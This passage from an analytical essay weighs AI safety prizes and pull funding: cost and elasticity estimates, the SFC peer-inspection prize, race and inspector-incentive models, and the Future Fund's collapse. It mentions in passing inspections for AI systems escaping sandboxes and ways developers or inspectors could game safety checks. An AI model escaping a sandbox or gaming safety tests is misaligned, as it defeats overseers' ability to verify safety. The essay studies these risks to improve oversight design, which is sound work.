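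The same $150 million a year would be a large sum for a specialist firm. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million, enough to employ 50 people for two years at $500,000 a year each. The prize fund would offer six times what such a firm spends annually. In AI verification, the Sheffield company estimated that total spending to date was under £15 million, which one year of the fund would exceed.

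The drug studies give a rough idea of how much new research the money might prompt. Filson and colleagues put the typical long-run elasticity between 0.25 and 1.5. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safety, so using that range assumes that AI companies respond to extra revenue as drug companies do and that research spending rises in line with new products.

An extra $150 million would raise Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion by 0.19 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.25, Anthropic would do 0.05 per cent more research, worth about $9 million a year. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would do 0.28 per cent more, worth about $54 million. Either way, the funder would pay far more than the new research costs. A prize open only to safety results might do better, because a general rise in revenue gives a company no reason to favour safety.

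The fund could make the market seven times as large for a specialist with $25 million in revenue. The low elasticity then implies 63 per cent more research, while the high one implies more than 18 times the current amount, which would cost more than the fund contains. Elasticities don't give useful estimates for changes this large, as with the vaccines that started from almost no sales.

### What the same people and chips would otherwise earn

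A frontier developer can't simply hire a second workforce to compete for a prize. Anthropic's employees each cost more than $100,000 a month, or at least $1.2 million a year, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Computing costs even more. If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went on research, the company was spending about $26 billion a year on research computing, or $5 million for each of its 5,300 employees. A researcher with an average share of that computing therefore costs about $6.2 million a year, and probably more, since many of the 5,300 don't do research.

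The table shows how many people various sums would support for a year at that rate, and at a specialist that spends $500,000 a head:

| Sum | People at Anthropic | People at a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3 | 40 |
| $150 million | 24 | 300 |
| $1.5 billion | 240 | 3,000 |

The specialist's staff would have far fewer chips, so the two columns don't represent the same research. A specialist is much better value for work that needs little computing, but may be unable to do work that needs a frontier model.

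These figures leave out whatever the researchers would have done otherwise. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how people and chips combine:

progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *K*⁰·⁴⁵

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* is the computing available for experiments. If a developer moves 5 per cent of its labour to a prize but none of its chips, its other progress slows by only 2.8 per cent, because the remaining researchers can each run more experiments. If it also moves 5 per cent of its chips, its other progress slows by 5 per cent. So a developer gives up less by pursuing a theoretical result than by pursuing a result that needs large experiments.

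A 5 per cent slowdown would leave the company about 18 days behind after a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion in the November report. If revenue followed research progress exactly, an 18-day delay at that pace would reduce annualised revenue by about $3 billion. Much of that revenue would go on costs, and sales depend on more than research, but $150 million would be poor compensation for the delay.

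Anthropic is also under financial pressure. Rubio-Licht reports that the company expects to incur $448 billion of spending commitments before the end of 2030 and told investors it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. A developer in that position will be reluctant to assign its best people to a contest run by someone else.

The law doesn't oblige Anthropic to choose the most profitable option. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors could therefore accept a prize that covered only part of what the company gave up, or do the work without one. Mowshowitz is doubtful in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness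 to make real sacrifices for safety, and he describes its core plan as using AI to improve AI, on the view that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Companies have reason to sound commercial when addressing investors, so Anthropic may do more for safety than its prospectus suggests.

The source of the people and chips also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take extra safety computing either from its customers or from research on more capable models. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, early safety work using computing taken from customers cuts the risk to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers the risk by less than one further percentage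 point.

The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, and in the model a regulator protects customers from losing too much. A prize sponsor has no such control, so the company would choose the cheapest source of staff, which might be its existing safety team. If Anthropic won a prize by moving 24 people from one safety problem to another, the funder's $150 million would only have changed which problem they worked on.

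### Contests the companies entered for little or no money

Frontier developers have put effort into some contests whose prize money was too small to matter to them financially. The ARC Prize of 2024 offered $600,000 to the first team whose program solved 85 per cent of a set of visual puzzles. Entrants had to publish their code and run it on limited hardware. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a similar set, but it used far more computing than the contest allowed and OpenAI kept its workings secret, so o3 could not win. OpenAI still announced the score in the broadcast that introduced o3, with the president of the ARC Prize as a guest. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI quoted their ARC scores when they launched models.

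The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, awards medals but no cash. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, called reaching it a long-standing grand challenge in AI, and DeepMind had described the Olympiad in similar terms a year before. OpenAI published its result two days before Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, then said his company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to be recognised first.

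XTX Markets, a trading firm, had offered $5 million for an AI model that reached the gold standard, provided its makers shared it publicly. OpenAI and Google kept their models private and so gave up any claim to the money, which is now about an hour's revenue for OpenAI.

These contests did not necessarily attract much effort. Three OpenAI researchers said in a podcast with the investment firm Sequoia Capital that they did the core work for the Olympiad in about two months, and they could rely on a general model that the company was building for its customers. OpenAI did this work without any prize money on offer, but it was a tiny part of the company's research.

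The Millennium Prizes offer $1 million per problem, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its Astra model in the summer of 2026, its researcher Noam Brown added, "Sadly, no Millennium Prize Problems (yet)", according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Brown mentioned roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. That excludes the cost of building Astra, but once a developer has the model, it can attempt a famous problem cheaply.

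In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of one Millennium problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans describes in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In November, another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI.

The companies haven't said they did any of this for prestige, so that motive is an inference. Brown also wrote that Astra "will be a major step for scientific reasoning", which is a claim about a product. MINT Research reports that OpenAI insisted on crediting the model with authorship, against a demand in the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. A company that cared only about solving the problems would have less reason to argue about credit. But mathematics is also a good way to train and test reasoning that customers pay for, and OpenAI might have worked on these problems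 even if nobody had ever offered a prize.

Prestige did not persuade the companies to accept the sponsors' terms. The ARC Prize and XTX Markets both wanted the winner to share its method, and the companies went without the prize money but still got the publicity. A safety funder that attracted companies through prestige might get a result that protected only one company's users.

Safety results are also harder to advertise. A high mathematics score helps sell a model, but a developer that finds a hidden fault in its own model has to explain it. Prestige may matter more to staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its filing that employees who come to doubt its commitment to safety may lose morale or leave. People who cost over $1 million a year are expensive to replace, so a prize that safety researchers respected could be worth more to the company than its cash value.

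Delaney suggests regular best-paper prizes for safety research at the main conferences. These would cost little, but judging them would take up experts' time, and they would honour individual researchers without requiring their employers to change their plans. A public ranking of how well each developer's models perform in a hidden-fault contest would put more pressure on the companies. But the companies would need to supply the models, and one that expected to rank last could refuse.

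### Paying rivals to inspect each other

One prize directly targets cooperation between frontier developers. On 10 October 2026 the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that SFC, a non-profit, was offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental organisations for what it calls independently supervised, peer-assisted (ISPA) inspections. These would take place before a company deploys a model and would look for dangers such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system extracting data from its sandbox (杨, 2026, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*).

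Each inspection involves three parties:

1. The independent supervisor is a non-governmental body with experience of auditing AI. It starts the inspection, takes the main responsibility for it and acts for the public.
2. The peer assistant is a rival frontier developer. The supervisor hires it as a contractor to supply expert staff, computing power and AI systems.
3. The inspected developer agrees to the inspection in order to improve its safety and earn trust.

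If two companies inspect each other, that counts as two inspections, and each needs all three roles.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, will provide at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. If the others gave $10 million, the total would reach the advertised maximum of $20 million. That is about twice the size of the AI Safety Fund, to which Tallinn also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

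"Non-governmental organisations" covers outside auditors and, read literally, the developers too. 杨 does not say how the money would be divided between supervisor and peer, and mentions no payment to the inspected company. The supervisor seems the natural recipient, since it organises everything and does the hiring. One candidate is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which was already working on auditing standards when it launched in January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

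A $20 million prize would pay for little work at the leading AI companies. If four developers all inspected one another, there would be 12 inspections, with about $1.7 million for each. At Anthropic's staff costs, that would pay for one person for 17 months, not including computing costs. An inspection that delayed a release could cost the inspected company much more. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, each day of delay would cost it about $22 million in sales, more than the entire prize.

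The inspected company also has to give a competitor some access to its unreleased model. An independent supervisor can limit what the competitor sees, but the competitor is useful only if it sees enough to notice problems that an ordinary auditor would miss.

Even so, the companies have reasons other than the prize to take part. An AI system that escapes or is stolen from one laboratory also endangers the other developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models, without payment from a sponsor. In September 2026 Elon Musk called on American and Chinese developers to test one another's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models.

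The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the plan within hours. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) suggests that the promise may last because it could help the companies avoid legislation. This is Ough's reading of their interests, and the companies have not said it themselves. He also notes that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment safety unit within a year of announcing it.

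Developers had already made these pledges, and six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of the year, so little of their willingness can be credited to the prize. By early December there was no public sign that any developer had accepted an ISPA inspection or responded to the offer. Two months is a short time to negotiate access to a competitor's secrets, so the silence is still weak evidence that developers will refuse.

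The prize could still help by paying for the supervisor. The developers could easily afford one, but an auditor that depends on their fees is less independent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as a duty to fix what they find. 杨 describes no such duty in the ISPA scheme, so a company could release a model even after an inspector reported a dangerous flaw.

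### What each sum could plausibly change

A prize of $5 million to $20 million can pay auditors and small teams, but it is too small to change what frontier developers want. It might get them to cooperate on something they already want, because somebody has to organise the work and none of them trusts the others to do so.

A funder spending $150 million a year could support about 300 specialists, a fifth of the 1,400 people who work on AI safety by the rough figure quoted earlier. At this scale, the money could quite plausibly draw in new firms. It could also plausibly scale up a device that nearly works, since the illustrative contract for inference-only kits would cost at most $560 million, less than the fund would spend in four years.

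Moving effort inside a frontier developer takes far more money. If a funder offered the whole $1.5 billion for one result, and Anthropic thought it had an even chance of winning, the offer would be worth $750 million to the company. That would pay for about 60 people and their chips for two years. If Anthropic expected those people to earn twice their cost on other work, it would assign only 30. That would be a real change for one research team, but a small share of the company's 5,300 employees.

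A larger shift would cost billions of dollars a year. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its plan for slowing AI with a hypothetical developer that uses 64 per cent of its computing for capability research and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. The plan would change those shares to 19 and 11 per cent. Moving an extra 7 per cent of computing to this other research would cost Anthropic alone about $2.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of spending.

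Donors who want to spend tens of billions a year could find the money. But much of their wealth consists of shares in these same companies, and Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The donors would be paying it to do something it can already afford to do. Larsen and Dean propose that the companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor check the figures, and cap the share that goes to capability research. The cap would require no payment to the companies, but all of them would have to be persuaded or made to accept it.

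## How paying for safety could backfire

Paying for safety can waste money on work that would have happened anyway, but it can also make AI more dangerous. A payment might speed up the companies that receive it, for example, or give inspectors a reason to look less carefully. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, because nobody has yet paid AI developers enough for the effects to show.

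### Rewards that work by adding speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers racing for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost time and money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

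Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If every developer skips them, each gains 1.5 times as quickly but may lose everything, so they would all be better off taking precautions whenever the risk is above 33 per cent. But a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins the whole prize. That is so tempting that unsafe conduct spreads unless the risk is above 78 per cent. Between those two levels, developers end up doing what is worse for all of them:

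1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The model counts only the developers' own losses. If it also counted harm to the public, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

Developers in the model can punish a reckless rival by slowing it down, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff to speed it up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the range where developers are stuck, penalties usually reduce unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient even more. In one such case, two careful developers that reward each other move at 2.5 times the normal careful speed, which makes them faster than a reckless rival.

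At lower risks, where developers gain from moving fast, strong penalties can hold back useful innovation, but rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

The model has no outside funder such as a charity. Developers that give rewards do worse than careful developers that only accept them, so few keep giving them. A charity would not have this problem because it is not in the race. But the winner of a cash prize can spend it on chips for its next AI system, so the prize may still speed up development. In the model, the extra speed is harmless if the winner takes precautions. People who think governments need more time to prepare for advanced AI would disagree.

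Few of the sums discussed so far would make much difference to the race, since even $150 million a year is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research budget. Paying auditors or device makers largely avoids the problem, because they don't train frontier models.

### Helping the more careful developer

A funder might hope to make the race safer by supporting the developer it trusts most. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show how this could go wrong. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety:

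performance = *B* × *K*ᵝ

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

*K* is the computing a developer uses for performance, and *S* is the computing it uses for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing is, and the exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve as the computing increases. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

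If all developers are alike, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely only when θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy leads a developer with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster to double its spending on both safety and performance. The chance falls to 8.5 per cent if θ is 0.5 but rises to 13.6 per cent if θ is 2, because in the second case the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

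A large enough subsidy for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may do harm, even if it goes to the more careful developer.

Jensen and colleagues consider two reasons a developer might be more careful than its rival. The first is that it believes safety is harder to achieve. In that case, subsidising it is reliably better than subsidising the rival only if their beliefs are very far apart and only the winner of the race poses a danger. The second is that it expects a disaster to be worse. It is then often better to subsidise the less careful developer, which would cut back on safety to keep up if the money went to its rival. With the subsidy it has less need to do so, and the careful developer won't cut back much even when it is behind.

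These results come from numerical solutions for selected parameter values. They assume that no developer can leave the race and that developers value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake might use a subsidy differently. The most important number, θ, is uncertain. Jensen and colleagues say researchers know far less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does.

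One suggestion is to study contracts in which a developer promises a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing. Such contracts resemble pull funding and would at least stop the developer from spending the whole subsidy on performance. The funder would still need a safety test that the developer could not game.

### Paying inspectors only for what they catch

A funder that pays for inspections might reward inspectors for finding problems. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, find that such rewards can destroy the market for good inspectors. They model a scheme in which the government makes AI companies hire private regulators. In their main example, a thorough regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a lax one catches none. Being thorough costs a regulator 1 unit of profit for each company it oversees. Companies can see how thorough their regulator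 is before deciding how to behave.

Suppose the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company a regulator catches:

1. A regulator invests in better tools and staff.
2. The companies notice and start behaving safely.
3. The regulator catches nobody, earns no bounties and loses 1 unit per company.
4. It cuts its costs and becomes lax.
5. The companies notice that too and go back to cutting corners.

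A larger bounty doesn't help, because a thorough regulator still has nobody to catch.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators whether or not they catch anyone, and taking the money back if they miss unsafe conduct. A thorough regulator whose companies behave well then earns 0.2 units per company, while a lax regulator whose companies cut corners earns nothing because it has to return its payment. Some regulators in the model still remain lax, and overly generous payments make companies too cautious where the risks are small. The government also needs its own way to find what the regulators missed, which may be nearly as hard as regulating the companies.

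The illustrative contract for inference-only kits has a milder form of this problem, because it promises attack teams $2 million for each design they defeat. If makers know that the attackers are good, they will submit only sturdy kits, and the attackers will rarely collect. The funder could instead pay the attackers a larger fee and reclaim part of it if somebody else defeats a kit within two years after they pass it.

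### Safety work that makes models more capable

Training from human feedback is a well-known case of safety research that also improved the product. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and companies then used it to make chatbots more useful. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Yuntao Bai and others used human feedback to train helpful and harmless assistants and found that both qualities scaled similarly with model size.

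A prize for such a method would also help developers build more capable AI. People usually reply that this overlap is welcome because it lowers the safety tax. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ is then low or even negative, and developers can make their systems safer without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were both safe and good at driving.

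The reply is a convincing reason to do the research, but it weakens the case for a prize, because companies will pay for a method that improves their products.

A good safeguard may also encourage a developer to take more risks. Suppose it cuts the chance of a serious accident from 5 per cent to 2 per cent for each model. If the developer responds by releasing three models instead of one, the chance of at least one serious accident is 5.9 per cent.

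Badly chosen prize rules could give winners a financial reason to want faster AI progress. *Proposal for an AI safety prize* proposes paying more for ideas used in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human work, than for ideas used in less advanced products. A winning idea that scaled to AGI within four years of the application deadline could earn a second award, so its inventor would profit if AGI arrived soon. A single inventor could do little to hasten AGI, but a company with a stake in the award might be able to.

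Sponsors can limit what entrants publish. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked entrants to an AI contest not to publish concrete plans for building AGI. Beckstead explains in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that they could submit dangerous material privately. Such limits keep this material from the public, but they don't stop a frontier developer from using its own prizewinning method to build a more capable model.

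### Windfalls, lobbying and publicity

The company most likely to win a prize may need it least. If a prize is offered for a monitoring tool, a developer that has nearly finished one can collect the money with little extra work, much as Pfizer and GSK collected most of the pneumococcal vaccine fund. Teams that need the prize to begin will stay out because they expect that developer to finish first.

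*Pulling on AI safety with money* therefore proposes choosing outcomes that current programmes are not on track to achieve. Before the funder commits, independent forecasters could estimate how likely each target is to be met without the prize. If a $100 million prize would make success certain, each additional result would cost $500 million on average for a target that had an 80 per cent chance anyway, but about $111 million for one that had a 10 per cent chance.

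Companies can also profit from changing the rules. In the contract for inference-only kits, the guaranteed order is worth $264 million above production costs, and two makers that pass in the same year split it. A kit may slow ordinary work by at most 5 per cent. Suppose one maker's kit slows it by 3 per cent and its rival's by 5 per cent. If the first maker persuades the funder to lower the limit to 4 per cent, the rival no longer qualifies and the first maker gains $132 million. It could present the change as a benefit to data centre operators. AI safety prizes have probably been too small to attract serious lobbying, but economists already expect vaccine makers with nearly finished products to lobby.

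The Future Fund gave itself two weeks after the announcement to change the rules of its contest, and after that it could only clarify them. A short deadline like this would force companies to lobby early, before they know exactly how their products will perform. The funder could also publish every request for a change and name the company that made it.

Lobbyists may also approach the judges. A later contest by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, kept its judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their work to one person's beliefs. Secrecy is reasonable for an essay prize, but with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, companies would want to know whether a judge owned shares in a competitor.

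A prize can also give a company a better reputation for safety than it deserves. A developer that wins a contest for finding planted faults might advertise its models as safe, although the contest tested only its tools. A developer can also get good publicity by sponsoring a prize. *Proposal for an AI safety prize* suggests OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies as sponsors and calls sponsorship "a PR win". A $10 million contribution would equal about 65 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its November run rate.

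Good publicity also attracts entrants, which is why Delaney wants famous people to endorse prizes and suggests a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award". That award would be named after the heads of two companies whose models its judges might have to assess. A sponsor could keep donors' names off the award and require winners who advertise it to publish their full test results.

### The prize that lost its funder

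The Future Fund's contest was meant to test whether large prizes work. The fund was looking for ways of giving that could grow quickly, and Beckstead wrote that it wanted "bold and decisive tests of prize-based philanthropy". On 23 September 2022 it offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. For example, it put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent, and would pay $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this estimate to 10 or 45 per cent.

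The fund made the final decisions itself. A panel of forecasters with strong track records would check for deserving entries the fund had passed over.

FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later, on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, updated the announcement with a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

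Grant recipients suffered too. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023) describes recipients who were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to. But researchers with grants could at least be paid while they worked, whereas contest entrants had spent up to seven weeks on essays without pay.

Open Philanthropy ran a much smaller replacement contest in 2023. It offered $225,000 in six prizes, and its top award of $50,000 was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's. The rules admitted anything published since the day the first contest opened, so people who had started work for the Future Fund could still enter, though they were lucky that another charity was interested in the same questions. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest drew 135 entries and awarded all six prizes.

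Open Philanthropy found the best recent challenge to its views outside its own contest. It awarded a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks. The tournament had finished in October 2022 without Open Philanthropy's money, so the prize can't have caused it. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

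### Making the promise hold

A funder can protect entrants by putting the money in escrow with a bank or trustee before anyone starts work. The holder must pay when a named judge confirms the result, and can return the money only if the deadline passes. The funder can't back out, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors normally can't take the money.

Escrow might not have saved the Future Fund's prizes, however. In 2023 a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud against the company's customers, and courts can sometimes recover stolen money from people who received it. Entrants therefore have reason to care where a donor's money came from, even when it is in escrow.

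Escrow also doesn't help if the judge can refuse to pay without giving a reason. XPRIZE kept its $10 million food prize because its rules gave the judges complete discretion. The escrow agreement should name another safety project to receive any unspent money. Otherwise, as the vaccine economists warned, the funder may pay for a poor product rather than leave the money locked up.

The main cost of escrow is lost investment income. If a funder puts the $560 million for inference-only kits in escrow for three years at 4 per cent a year, when it could have earned 15 per cent elsewhere, it gives up about $222 million. A bank guarantee could be much cheaper. The bank would promise to pay if the funder didn't, and a fee of 1 per cent a year would come to about $17 million over the three years. But the bank would probably want a claim on the funder's investments, and it would charge more if it thought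 they were risky.

If donors hold most of their wealth in AI shares, a safety prize backed by those shares could lose value just when people most needed the result. A serious accident involving an Anthropic model would make safety research more urgent, but would probably also lower the company's share price. A treaty that restricted training would create demand for inference-only kits, but could make AI companies less valuable. To still have $560 million after the shares halved in value, the funder would need to start with $1.12 billion of them.

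Shares also give the people running the prize a conflict of interest. If an entrant found a dangerous fault in one of Anthropic's models, announcing it could reduce the value of the prize fund. The OpenAI Foundation would have the same problem with OpenAI's models.

A donor can remove both problems by selling enough shares to cover the whole promise and putting the proceeds in escrow, though the Associated Press reports that many of Anthropic's employees can't do that until next spring. The donor gives up any later gain on those shares but can offer a smaller prize, because entrants who trust the promise don't need compensation for the risk of default. If the donor instead promises a fixed number of shares, entrants bear the risk that the share price will fall, and cautious ones will want a larger prize.
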